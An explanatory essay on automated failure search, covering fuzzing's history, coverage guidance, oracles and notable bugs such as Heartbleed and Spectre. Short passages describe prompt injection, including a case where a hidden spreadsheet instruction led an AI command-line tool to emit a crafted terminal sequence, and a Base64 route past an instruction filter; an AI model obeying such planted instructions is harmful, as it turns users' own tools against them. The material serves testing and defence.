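# Automated search for unanticipated kinds of failure in software and AI systems

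## What counts as a new kind of failure, and what does an automated search consist of?

An automated search for failures is a loop that a machine can run unattended. It generates an input, feeds it to the system under test, checks whether anything went wrong, and repeats. The best-known form is fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for failures. It dates from 1990, when researchers fed random input to UNIX utilities. Chip designers now run similar searches on processor designs, and AI developers run them on language models as part of red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses. *SoK* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) credits Google's OSS-Fuzz service with helping to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 open-source projects. It is hard to tell from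 these totals how many kinds of failure they include.

A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. Programmers have understood this for decades. CISA's *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities*, an alert the US cybersecurity agency published with the FBI in February 2025, calls such bugs unforgivable, yet SecurityWeek (2025) reported three types of them at ranks 11, 14 and 16 in that year's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Another buffer overflow matters to whoever runs the affected program, but nobody else learns anything from it.

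*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed in January 2018 that a processor can leak secrets through work it has discarded. While a fast processor waits for a slow value to arrive from memory, it guesses which way the program will go, works ahead, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, the processor's small fast memory, and an attacker who times memory reads can recover the secret from those traces. Designers had assumed that discarded work had no bearing on security. No programmer had made a mistake, and patching one program would not have helped.

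### Instance, variant and class

An instance is one concrete failure in one system. For example, a PDF reader lacks a length check, so an overlong font name overruns its buffer. In an AI example from PentesterLab (2026), a command-line tool built on a language model read a spreadsheet containing a hidden instruction and, as a result, printed a specially crafted control sequence to the user's terminal.

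A failure class is a mechanism that many instances share and that recurs across different systems. Examples include buffer overflow and prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions contained in material it should only read, such as a web page or spreadsheet. Security catalogues make a similar distinction between classes and instances. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of weakness, while a CVE number identifies a specific vulnerability in a specific product.

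A variant falls between the two. It uses a known mechanism by a new route, often after a fix for the original has shipped. Suppose the makers of the PDF reader add their length check, and an attacker then supplies numbers so large that the calculated buffer size wraps round to a small value. The check passes and the data overruns the buffer anyway. (The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, cites this pairing of wraparound and overrun as a chain of weaknesses so common that it has its own number.) The equivalent for a language model might be a hidden instruction that a filter stops in plain English but lets through in Base64.

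Where one class ends and another begins is a matter of judgement. MITRE's *Common Terms Cheatsheet* sets out four levels of abstraction: pillar, class, base and variant. (Its "class" is much more abstract than the sense given above, and its "variant" means a weakness tied to one type of language, technology or resource.) Spectre looks old or new depending on the level one picks. MITRE's *CWE-1420* covers leaks during transient execution, which is work a processor does ahead of time and then discards. It is a base-level entry under the heading "Incorrect Resource Transfer Between Spheres", and at the level of that heading one can claim that Spectre was nothing new in 2018. The base level seems the better place to stop, because MITRE defines it as the level at which a description has enough detail to suggest specific methods of detection and prevention. A kind of failure is new, in a sense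 worth caring about, if existing defences gave people no way to detect or prevent it.

A failure built from known techniques can still be a new kind. Kocher and colleagues assembled Spectre from such techniques, and researchers had known some of the side channels for decades, according to *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023). The same paper nevertheless calls Spectre and its sibling Meltdown the first of a new class. The combination did something new. Earlier attacks of this type only observed computations that a program was going to perform legitimately, whereas Spectre triggers computations that are ordinarily impossible, according to *Spectre is here to stay* (2019).

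The HTTP/2 Bomb, too, combines existing methods, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *AI-Assisted Researchers Uncover ‘HTTP/2 Bomb’ Attack That Can Cripple Major Web Servers*. One machine can use it to fill tens of gigabytes of a web server's memory within seconds. Exhausting a server's memory is a very old way to bring it down, so this attack looks like a variant, though the distinction may not matter to administrators whose servers crash.

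### The four parts of a search

Every automated search has a generator, which makes the inputs, and a test oracle, which is the rule for deciding whether an observed behaviour is a failure. Most also have guidance, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose what to try next. Triage then turns the resulting reports into a list of distinct, confirmed problems. Abarajithan and colleagues arrived at roughly this division by surveying 52 fuzzers for chip designs, and it also applies well to software and AI.

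A toy program in *Fuzzing* (Godefroid, 2020) takes a whole number x, adds 3, and aborts if the result is 13. Otherwise it returns 0. The bug therefore appears only when x = 10.

A generator that picks 32-bit numbers at random has one chance in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of landing on 10 with each try. At one run per second, the average wait is around 136 years. Software fuzzers usually use coverage to guide the search, which means they keep and mutate inputs that execute code not executed before. This doesn't help here, because 9 and 4,000,000 take the same path through the program and nothing marks 9 as closer. Godefroid's solution is whitebox fuzzing, which works from the conditions in the program's code. The fuzzer runs the program with x = 0 and records that this run depended on x + 3 not being 13. It then reverses that condition and passes it to a constraint solver, which returns x =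 10, and the next run aborts.

An abort is about the easiest failure for an oracle to detect. If the program instead returned another customer's bank balance at x = 10, without any error, the generator would find the same input and the same faulty line would run, but an oracle that checks only for crashes would record a clean run. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test the software inside devices, separately measures whether an input reached the faulty code, whether it met the conditions that trigger the bug, and whether a crash followed. A search can trigger a bug thousands of times without reporting it. Six of the 52 chip fuzzers in the survey by Abarajithan and colleagues have no pass/fail oracle and report only which parts of a design they exercised.

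Triage is harder when many inputs crash the program than when only one does. For example, nearly 17 million inputs (2²⁴) would crash it for the same reason if it compared only the last byte of the sum with 13. Someone has to recognise that these crashes come from one bug, work out the cause and decide whether it matters. This is also when someone is most likely to notice that a cause is unfamiliar.

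People still do much of the work in an automated search. According to *Orion* (2025), human analysts choose the target, write the harness (the code that feeds inputs to it), design the seeds from which the search starts, and handle the triage. Typically only the run itself is automated. Each choice the analysts make reflects an idea of where failures are likely to be.

A search for failures in a language model has the same three parts. The generator is often another language model that writes prompts, the guidance is a score used to choose promising prompts to build on, and the oracle is often a third model that labels the replies.

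### What "open-ended" means

Most searches have a target failure from the start, such as a crash or a reply that contains instructions for making a weapon. An open-ended search has no fixed target failure, and it uses its earlier finds to produce later ones. Ordinary coverage-guided fuzzing falls between the two. It builds new inputs from old ones, but it reuses inputs that reached new code, whether or not they caused a failure, and its oracle stays the same throughout.

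*Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes a system closer to the full idea. James Kettle, the director of research at the security firm PortSwigger, built a language-model system that invents HTTP desync attacks, in which two web servers disagree about where one request ends and the next begins. In the last stage of its design, which he calls the cascade, each technique that works is used to generate further ideas. The oracle is deliberately loose. It sends a normal request that reliably gets the same response, sends it again alongside a suspect request on a separate connection, and looks for any change in the response. Kettle argues that because any change counts, the oracle can detect kinds of desync that he does not know exist. That seems right, but the comparison only registers one request contaminating another, so it would miss a failure that harms only the sender's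 own request.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines open-endedness more formally. A system is open-ended if what it produces continues to be both novel and learnable to some observer, so whether a system qualifies depends on the observer. The paper acknowledges that novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage. A search can keep surprising its observer indefinitely without ever reaching the region that contains the worst failure.

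### Three questions for a claimed discovery

Announcements of automated discoveries use "new" for anything from a bug that lacks a CVE number to a mechanism nobody had imagined. Three questions pull these apart:

1. Had anyone described this kind of failure before?
2. Did someone build the search to look for it?
3. Did the oracle recognise it, or did a person reading the output?

For the thousandth buffer overflow the answers are yes, yes and the oracle. Most cases take more work.

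It is hard to establish that a kind of failure has never been described before, partly because catalogues lag behind discoveries. CVE Find's *CWE-1420 Detail* (2024) dates the transient-execution entry to 29 February 2024, six years after Spectre became public, and Constable, writing for Intel, describes a two-year joint effort behind the new entries. Finding no match in the catalogue is therefore weak evidence of novelty. Expertise is a better check, though an awkward one in Kettle's case because he both built the system and judged its originality. He picked desync attacks because he had researched them for four years and would recognise a known technique. When he simply asked a model for novel techniques, its best answers were unoriginal but obscure enough to fool a newcomer to the field. His rule of thumb for significance is that a trigger that works on several different servers is probably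 a real research discovery, while one that works on a single server may be a one-off bug.

Searches vary in how specifically they are built to find a particular kind of failure. Tools that test a processor for named weaknesses are at one extreme, and MITRE warns that they may be of no use against unknown ones. Testing with random bytes is near the other extreme. Kettle's system falls in between, since he kept the words "desync" and "smuggling" out of the prompt that generated ideas, but those ideas then had to pass a test for desync.

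Whether the oracle or a person recognized the failure determines who gets the credit and how far anyone can rely on the search next time. If a researcher spotted something odd in a log that the oracle had passed as clean, the same search without that researcher would have missed it.

### Why it matters, and where people disagree

If a million generated inputs produce no failure reports, a system's makers have learned only about the failures that those inputs could cause and that the oracle could recognise. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who moved from formal proof to fuzzing, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's point that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He adds that the number of bugs a search finds depends as much on the state of the system, including how far earlier fuzzing has already hardened it, as on how clever the search is. A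 search may therefore report nothing just because earlier fuzzing had already exposed the bugs it could find.

Exhaustive search does not remove the problem. The toy program has only two paths, and Godefroid notes that exploring both with a whitebox fuzzer proves the program contains no buffer overflow. But the fuzzer cannot check whether adding 3 was the right calculation.

If past broad searches have sometimes found kinds of failure that nobody had in mind, then a broad search that finds nothing is at least weak evidence against unknown dangers. Otherwise, it is evidence only about the known ones.

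Sceptics argue that automated search only finds more failures of kinds people already know. Abarajithan and colleagues say that, for hardware, the oracle must explicitly define every class of failure a campaign is meant to find, and that failures it doesn't check for go undetected. Godefroid, an advocate of fuzzing, grants that human testers can reveal design flaws that automated tools cannot. His best example also fits the sceptics' account fairly well. SAGE, Microsoft's whitebox fuzzer, had run for over 1,000 machine-years by 2020 and found many new vulnerabilities in hundreds of Windows parsers and Office applications, but the kind he names, buffer overflows, was already well known.

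The opposing argument is that people search where they expect to find something, and a machine doesn't have to. In Kettle's experiment, the trigger that compromised the most websites came from a line in an old web standard about a content type meant for servers' responses. Kettle writes that he would never have paid it much attention, but putting that content type in a request exposed more than 200 sites. This was still a variant of a known class of vulnerability, and the oracle was checking for that class. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) claims a wholly new class, though it emerged with a human researcher involved again.

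The disagreement is more about oracles than about generators. Sceptics can easily accept that a machine can produce an input no person would have typed, but they doubt that it can tell when the result is a new kind of failure. Their argument is strongest where someone has to define each violation for the oracle in advance, as in much of hardware testing. It is weaker where the oracle checks for an effect, such as a crash or a changed answer, because an effect can have a cause that nobody has described. Such a search could output a new class of failure labelled only as a "crash", but someone would still have to read the report and see that the cause is unfamiliar. It is debatable whether the discovery happens when the search produces the report or when the reader recognises that the cause is new.

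## How do fuzzers explore a program, and what kinds of bug have they found?

Fuzzing began with noise on a phone line. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe how one of them was working over a dial-up connection on a stormy night, and the rain kept putting stray characters into his commands. The noise was no surprise, but the characters crashed basic Unix programs, which should at worst have printed an error message. The University of Wisconsin's page on fuzz testing lists the original assignment, set for a graduate class in autumn 1988. The journal version of the study came out in December 1990.

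Their generator, a program called fuzz, produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, and a script fed these to one utility after another. A second program imitated a terminal so that they could test editors such as vi. They used a crude oracle that counted a run as a failure only if the utility crashed or hung, regardless of what it printed. They tested 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix, though they tried only one utility on one of the versions. On the other six, between 24% and 33% of the utilities crashed or hung. IBM's AIX, which had been through commercial product testing, had a failure rate of 24.5%, hardly better than the rest.

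Miller and colleagues then read the source code to find out why. One of the most common causes was writing past the end of an array without checking the length of the input. Other programs followed invalid pointers. The debugger adb hung because it kept waiting for the end of a line after the file had ended. A unit-conversion program caught arithmetic errors, added one to a counter, and returned to the same faulty line in an endless loop.

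Most of the mistakes, they wrote, were things that "experienced programmers already know". The Internet worm had recently broken into machines through gets(), an input routine with no way to limit how much it reads, and the random tests crashed two utilities through the same routine. The method also had a precedent. In *Has this been discussed on-list?*, McIlroy (2022) recalls a simpler, single-shot test by a colleague named Dennis, which he associates with buffer overflow.

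The random characters `!o%8f` crashed csh, a command shell. In csh, an exclamation mark means "repeat the last command that began with the following text". No earlier command began with o%8f, so csh passed the message "o%8f: Event not found." as the first argument to printf, the C language's printing routine. printf treats a percent sign in that argument as the start of a formatting instruction. It interpreted %8f as a decimal number eight characters wide and tried to fetch a number that csh had not supplied, which crashed the shell. After finding the cause, Miller and colleagues wrote a second string by hand, `!o%888888888f`, which made most versions of csh print spaces more or less endlessly.

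Programmers now call this a format-string bug, and it later became a well-known way to attack programs. It is the study's best candidate for a new kind of failure. Miller and colleagues mention no earlier case, though there may have been one. Nobody had designed the random search to look for this bug, and the oracle registered only a crash, so people had to work out the cause. They understood the mechanism but apparently not how much it would matter. They filed the bug under "interaction effects" and attributed it partly to careless programming. They raised the danger of an attack for the buffer overflows, but not for this bug.

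### The coverage-guided loop

Random characters rarely get past a program's first few checks. The fuzzers that replaced the 1990 design get further because they build on partial successes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, call AFL and libFuzzer the two most popular fuzzers of this sort. Leaving out the details in which the two differ, both repeat these steps:

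1. Choose an input from the corpus, which at the start contains only the seeds.
2. Mutate it, for instance by flipping a bit or increasing a number.
3. Run the program on the result and record which edges the run takes. An edge is a jump from one block of code to another, and extra instructions inside the program note each one.
4. If the run fails, save the input and report it.
5. If the run doesn't fail but takes an edge that no earlier run has taken, add the input to the corpus. Otherwise discard it.

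AFL also keeps an input that takes a familiar branch sufficiently more often than before, and libFuzzer similarly counts how often each branch runs.

Here is a five-line program with a bug behind four nested conditions:

```
def check(s):                      # s holds four bytes
    if s[0] == "O":
        if s[1] == "P":
            if s[2] == "E":
                if s[3] == "N": crash()
```

A byte has 256 possible values, so a generator that picks four bytes at random has a 1 in 256⁴ chance of producing OPEN. It would need about 4.3 billion tries on average, as with the toy program in the first section.

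Now suppose a coverage-guided fuzzer starts from the seed AAAA, and each mutation puts a random byte at one randomly chosen position. The chance of getting an O in first place is 1/4 × 1/256, or one in 1,024. An input with that O takes a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps OAAA. The corpus now holds two inputs, and only OAAA can reach the next edge in one mutation. If the fuzzer picks between them at random, the P takes 2,048 tries on average. As the corpus grows, the E takes 3,072 and the N 4,096. The average total is 10,240 tries.

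At a thousand runs per second, that takes about ten seconds, compared with fifty days for the random generator. With eight nested conditions, it would take 74 seconds, compared with 585 million years. The speedup comes entirely from step 5. Without it, the same mutator would never crash the program, because it would start from AAAA every time and change only one byte.

The saving depends on how the programmer wrote the check. If the program compared all four bytes at once, a partial match would reach no new edge, so the fuzzer would keep mutating AAAA. Since this mutator changes only one byte at a time, it would never produce OPEN. Fuzzers do struggle with constants and checksums, as *Orion* notes, and people often get them past such checks by supplying suitable seeds.

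### What OSS-Fuzz has found

OSS-Fuzz runs this loop continuously on open-source software. The totals in the first section are as of May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. The best breakdown by bug type is older and comes from *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021), which draws on 23,907 reports on 316 projects from May 2016 to October 2020. The table below uses the study's grouping, except for the last row, which covers the remaining reports.

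| Main effect | Types of bug | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops or runs out of resources | Timeout, out of memory, null dereference, stack overflow, memory leak, abort signal | 12,316 | 52% |
| The program's logic goes wrong | Integer overflow, assertion violation, undefined shift, division by zero | 5,613 | 23% |
| The program reads memory it shouldn't | Buffer overflow read, uninitialised value, read after free | 3,232 | 14% |
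| The program writes past a buffer | Buffer overflow write | 438 | 2% |
| Various | All other types | 2,308 | 10% |

All the named types were known before fuzzing. Several are in the 1990 study under other names: a timeout is a hang, a null dereference follows a pointer that points nowhere, and a buffer overflow is a write or read past the end of an array. Ding and Le Goues compared the bugs with MITRE's 2020 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses and matched seven entries. Judged by the three questions from the first section, these types were largely anticipated, because people had already described them, the search had checks for them, and the oracle recognised them. Many of those checks come from sanitizers, which are built into the program under test.

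However, Ding and Le Goues sorted the bugs by the "crash type" that OSS-Fuzz's software assigns to each report. This label records what the oracle detected, which may differ from the cause. Under this scheme, the csh bug would have been recorded as just another crash. Counting labels therefore can't rule out that some of the 4,054 timeouts had a cause nobody had seen before.

It seems unlikely that many bugs with strange mechanisms went unnoticed. Developers had fixed 18,759 of the bugs when Ding and Le Goues collected the data, half of them within about five days, and fixing a bug usually requires understanding it. But a strange mechanism that developers noticed might not have reached a public catalogue, since only 98 of the bugs appeared in CVE records.

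The fuzzing loop also affects which known kinds of bug fuzzers find early. OSS-Fuzz took a median of 32 days to detect a timeout, compared with 4.8 days across all bug types (both figures exclude bugs that were hard to reproduce or that came up constantly). Ding and Le Goues suggest that coverage measures often ignore how many times a loop in the program repeats. The fuzzer then doesn't keep inputs that make the program slightly slower, so it can't build on them to reach a timeout.

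### The exponential cost of the next bug

Fuzzing has found over 50,000 bugs, but Böhme and Falk give reasons to doubt that a much larger fleet of machines would reach the strange ones. They used more than four CPU-years of AFL and libFuzzer runs on almost 300 programs to study how adding machines affects bug finding, and found two main regularities, which they call empirical laws. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines, while finding each additional bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again.

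Their explanation starts from a simple model in which every input is an independent random draw. If bug *i* has probability *pᵢ* of being hit by any one input, the chance that *n* inputs find it is 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. The expected number of bugs found is the sum over all of them:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Adding machines works well for finding a single bug. While *n* is far below 1/*pᵢ*, doubling the inputs roughly doubles the chance of finding the bug. Once *n* is well past 1/*pᵢ*, the fuzzer has almost certainly found it, and further inputs don't help. So at any moment, nearly every bug is either almost certain to have been found or very unlikely to have been, with only a narrow band in between. Doubling the machines moves that band to bugs about half as likely. If there are roughly as many bugs at each level of rarity, each doubling adds about the same small number of bugs to those found.

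Suppose a program has infinitely many bugs, where one input in a thousand triggers the first, one in ten thousand triggers the second, one in a hundred thousand triggers the third, and so on. Suppose also that each machine runs a million inputs an hour.

| Machines | Expected bugs found in an hour | Time to find what one machine finds in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 60 minutes |
| 10 | 4.7 | 6 minutes |
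| 100 | 5.7 | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 3.6 seconds |

At each step, the second column rises by one and the third falls by a factor of ten. This illustrates Böhme and Falk's claim that an attacker with exponentially more machines finds a given known vulnerability exponentially faster, but some unknown vulnerability only linearly faster. In their data, 512 machines would need less than a minute to reproduce crashes that took one machine almost six hours.

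The law rests on strong simplifications. Böhme and Falk simulated fuzzing on hundreds of machines by dividing the time stamps of ordinary runs. A six-hour run thus represents a much shorter run on many machines that instantly share every useful input. Real machines can't share inputs instantly, so finding the next bug should take more computing power than the law predicts. Böhme and Falk also used known vulnerabilities in benchmark programs as a proxy for unknown ones.

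The mathematics also applies only to a fuzzer whose chance of hitting each bug stays fixed. A coverage-guided fuzzer's chances change with every input it keeps, as the OPEN example shows, so for those fuzzers the law is a pattern in the data with a plausible explanation. The law fails if only one bug is left, or if all the remaining bugs are equally likely to be hit. The data are also irregular in places. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 simulated machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did, and on the XML library libxml2, coverage suddenly began to grow faster partway through.

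Perhaps the most important condition is that the fuzzer stays the same. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners whose reactions Böhme and Falk collected, replied that better mutators and feedback can reduce the computation needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. The OPEN program supports his claim, since the random generator would need more than 400,000 machines to match the coverage-guided fuzzer.

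In the formula, *pᵢ* is zero for a new kind of failure if the generator can't produce the triggering input or the oracle can't recognise the result, and no number of machines will help. If the new kind shows up as a crash, *pᵢ* is above zero, though it may be extremely small.

### Harnesses written by language models

A fuzzer also cannot find a bug in code that its harness never runs. People used to write nearly all harnesses by hand, and large projects never had enough of them. Language models have begun to write the missing ones.

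Google (2024) reported 26 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found with "AI-generated and enhanced fuzz targets" (its term for harnesses). According to SC Media, the work brought more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects under test, and Google said it could not have discovered the 26 bugs without the new harnesses. Google singled out a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet depends on. The Hacker News (2024) describes it as an out-of-bounds memory write, a similar kind of bug to the array errors of 1990.

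*Orion*, a 2025 system from NVIDIA, uses the model for more of the work. The model chooses which functions to test, writes seeds and harnesses for them, and examines the crashes. Orion reduced human effort by a factor of 46 to 204, depending on the stage, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the clib library. It chooses targets by ranking functions by how likely they are to contain bugs that sanitizers can detect. This is sensible when fuzzing resources are limited, but it steers the search towards kinds of failure for which checks already exist.

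The largest recent list of findings is from FuzzingBrain. Its spring 2026 update, *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, reports generating 472 harnesses for 58 libraries in and around the Chromium browser within two weeks, and filing 30 vulnerabilities as a result. These figures are self-reported, and the update doesn't report how much of the harness code a language model wrote. Heap buffer overflows are the most common of the team's 41 new findings since February, followed by denial of service and a cluster of memory-allocation bugs. A few findings are of other kinds, such as a bytecode mismatch in the JavaScript engine V8 that FuzzingBrain labels a correctness bug, but interpreters that handle programs incorrectly are also an old problem.

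On this evidence, generated harnesses have changed how many bugs fuzzers find and where, but not what kinds. This is roughly what one would expect, since a new harness gives the fuzzer more code to run but doesn't change the oracle. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, present the strict oracle as an advantage. They write that AI agents that scan code directly often report problems that aren't real, whereas OSS-Fuzz has a false-positive rate near zero. The automatic patches they announced in July 2026 are for memory-safety bugs in C and C++.

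Repairing an old harness can be as productive as writing a new one. FuzzingBrain checked 586 existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses and submitted fixes for dozens of them. The repaired harnesses then exposed two bugs in the libraries they test. One, an ordinary read past the end of a buffer, had been in OpenSSL for 25 years.

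## Which failures can an automated search recognise?

A computer can generate a million test inputs in minutes, but something then has to decide whether the program handled each one correctly. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) call this the oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. By then, researchers had studied how to generate inputs automatically for nearly four decades, but none of the advances helped with checking the results. Donaldson points out that random inputs for a compiler are trivial to produce, but it is difficult to generate programs for which the compiler should give a meaningful result, and also difficult to know whether that result is right.

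Formally, an oracle D accepts or rejects a behaviour *a*. Barr and colleagues compare it with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that is always right:

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a). Everything it accepts is correct, so it never misses a failure.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a). It accepts everything that is correct, so it never raises a false alarm.

In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete. Fuzzers mostly use oracles that are close to complete but very far from sound. Which failures an oracle can detect also depends on what the tester records. Behaviour can include running time, heat and power consumption as well as output, but an oracle can't detect a timing leak if nobody measures the running time.

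### Crashes and sanitizers

The simplest oracle counts a run as a failure if the program crashes or hangs. It can be used without knowing what the program is for, so Miller and colleagues could apply it to 88 different utilities. It raises few false alarms, but it misses every failure that causes neither a crash nor a hang.

Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, rarely crashed the servers it affected. It had been there for two years when it became public on 7 April 2014. The bug was in OpenSSL's handling of heartbeats, a little-known extension to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back to show that the connection is still alive. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. If an attacker sent a few bytes and claimed to have sent thousands, the server returned those few bytes followed by whatever came next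 in its memory, which could include passwords and private keys. This seldom caused a crash because the neighbouring memory usually belonged to the same program.

AddressSanitizer, an option in the two main free C compilers, detects such a read. It puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory and checks the program's reads and writes, so a program that runs past the end of a block stops with an error. The same input that gets a normal-looking reply from an ordinary server therefore produces a crash report from one built with AddressSanitizer. The checks make a program about 1.8 times slower. Valgrind, an older tool for the same job, makes it about 20 times slower, a serious handicap when a fuzzer needs millions of runs.

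A year after Heartbleed was disclosed, Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, tested whether the general-purpose fuzzer AFL could have caught it. AFL could only feed files to a program at the time, so he wrote a small application in which two copies of OpenSSL carry out a TLS handshake with each other, without a network, and save each message to a file. AFL then mutated the first message and fed it back in. He used OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last vulnerable version, with AddressSanitizer switched on. After about six hours, AFL reported its first crash, a 32,768-byte read past the end of a 17,736-byte block in the function that processes heartbeats.

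Böck knew the bug was there. He tried not to use specific knowledge of it, but he chose to fuzz the part of the protocol where it could be triggered. He also concedes that AFL was barely known in early 2014 and probably not in a state to find Heartbleed easily. But a fuzzer had found Heartbleed before his experiment. The security firm Codenomicon found it with one built specifically for the protocol, after Neel Mehta of Google had already found it. Wheeler (2015), in *Heartbleed found with american fuzzy lop (afl) and Address Sanitizer (ASan)*, concluded that developers working in C or C++ should seriously consider using the two tools together.

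Heartbleed did enormous damage, but it was a familiar kind of failure. Programmers had known for decades about reads past the end of a buffer. AddressSanitizer, the oracle in Böck's experiment, was built to detect such reads and recognised the bug without help.

The other sanitizers work on the same principle. *Mutation Analysis* (Gopinath, Görz and Groce, 2022) lists separate ones for uninitialised memory, threads that interfere with each other, undefined behaviour and floating-point errors. Each was written to detect a kind of bug that someone had already identified. None of them would report an error if a server sent one customer another customer's record, provided the server read the record from valid memory.

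Most OSS-Fuzz harnesses detect failures only through crashes and sanitizers. For *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of 1,068 harnesses from 127 projects and found that 682 (63.9%) contain no explicit oracle. Another 367 contain assertions or deliberate aborts, but in half of those the checks only confirm that the harness has valid inputs and is working properly. Overall, 81.1% have no functional oracle, which is a check that the library worked correctly.

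The compression library C-Blosc2 has some harnesses that check their results and some that don't. One calculates a checksum in different ways and stops if the results disagree. Another compresses random data and frees the memory without checking the output, so a compressor that silently destroyed its input would pass. The crashes, timeouts and memory errors that dominate OSS-Fuzz's reports therefore reflect both the faults in the software and what the harnesses can detect.

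### Comparing implementations

Differential testing runs the same input through several programs that should behave the same way and reports any differences. It could have exposed Heartbleed without monitoring memory access, because a correct implementation would have ignored the malformed heartbeat that OpenSSL answered.

Comparing several implementations of the same rules works well when the rules are too intricate for anyone to say offhand what the right answer is. Web browsers, for example, use certificates to check that a site is genuine, and the standards for accepting one are long. Brubaker, Jana and colleagues (2014), in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, cut real certificates into parts and recombined them at random into more than eight million "frankencerts". They gave these to several TLS libraries and found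 208 discrepancies between them. One exposed a serious flaw in GnuTLS and MatrixSSL that let anyone with a valid certificate in an old format act as a certificate authority and issue fake certificates for any website.

Faulty certificate checks were already a familiar kind of failure, and Brubaker and colleagues built their search to find them. But the oracle didn't need a description of any particular fault. It reported when two libraries disagreed, and people worked out which one was wrong and why. This is an advantage over a sanitizer if the aim is to find something unanticipated, although here the search found unanticipated routes to a known kind of failure.

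A differential oracle cannot detect a mistake that every implementation shares, as can happen when several programmers misread the same sentence in a standard. It also reports many differences that don't matter. In *SmartOracle*, Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim (2026) fuzzed four JavaScript engines for 48 hours and collected about 10,000 cases in which at least one engine's output differed from the others'. Most such differences are legitimate. For example, when a program retrieves the text of a certain kind of function, Safari's engine includes the function's name while Chrome's and Firefox's leave it out, and the JavaScript standard allows both. Reading 10,000 differences at an optimistic one minute each would take a person about four working weeks. Even after software has grouped similar cases, a novice may need over half an hour for a single group.

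### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing needs only one implementation. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and checks whether it does. For heartbeats, for example, raising the stated length without adding to the message should never produce a longer reply.

Databases are a good example because their worst bugs are often silent. A crash is easy to spot, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Database Management System Fuzzing* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes logic bugs, where a query returns the wrong rows, as usually hidden. SQLancer, a tool from Manuel Rigger and his collaborators, looks for these bugs with several oracles. One of them, ternary logic partitioning, uses the fact that a condition in SQL, the standard database query language, can be true, false or unknown.

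Suppose a table has three rows, in which column *c* holds 3, 8 and nothing at all. The tool asks for every row, and then asks three narrower questions:

| Query condition | Rows it should return |
|---|---|
| None | 3, 8, empty |
| c > 5 | 8 |
| NOT (c > 5) | 3 |
| (c > 5) IS NULL | empty |

The last three answers together must match the first. If the database loses the empty row in the last query, the combined answer has two rows instead of three, which proves there is a bug. As Donaldson stresses, nobody needs to know the correct set of rows. Rigger and Su (2020) reported 175 bugs from this method in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, in systems including MySQL and SQLite. Of these, 77 were logic bugs, and the rest were crashes and unexpected errors.

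This oracle misses any fault that affects both answers equally. If the database drops the row containing 8 from every query's result, the two answers still match.

Metamorphic testing can work even where no single right answer exists. The languages that programmers use to draw graphics leave the precision of some arithmetic open, so two graphics chips may correctly draw slightly different pictures from the same program. In his GraphicsFuzz project, Donaldson rewrote such programs in ways that shouldn't change the picture, and compared the pictures from the original and the rewritten version on the same device. The project found bugs in every combination of chip and driver it tested. One of them allowed a malicious web page on a Samsung phone to capture the contents of other browser tabs. An oracle that compares pictures can report only that they differ, so it takes a person to realise that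 a difference might mean a leak. (A similar comparison later exposed Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD processors.)

Fuzzers that watch for crashes can use either of these methods with very little extra code. Böck's Fuzzing Project describes checks for bugs in OpenSSL's arithmetic on very large numbers. One check squares a number, multiplies the same number by itself, and compares the results, which is a metamorphic relation. Another compares OpenSSL's answer with that of a different library, libgcrypt. An assertion stops the program if the answers disagree, and AFL records this as a crash.

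### Written specifications and unusual runs

An oracle can also check behaviour against a document. The standard for heartbeats required the receiver to silently discard any message whose stated length was too large, so an oracle built from that sentence would have counted any reply from OpenSSL to such a message as a failure. Researchers have worked on this approach more than any other. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012, and 317 of them concern formal specifications. They add that most testers in industry don't have formal specifications.

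An automated search can sometimes use ordinary documentation to recognise failures. In *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries*, Duan, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the documentation for 7,718 functions in twelve numerical and machine-learning libraries and record which inputs each function accepts. Their fuzzer then generated inputs within those limits. It flagged crashes, as well as results that were infinite or "not a number" when the documentation gave no reason for them. It reported 74 issues, of which developers have confirmed 43. The check is precise but very narrow, since it would miss a function that returned 7 when the correct answer was 8.

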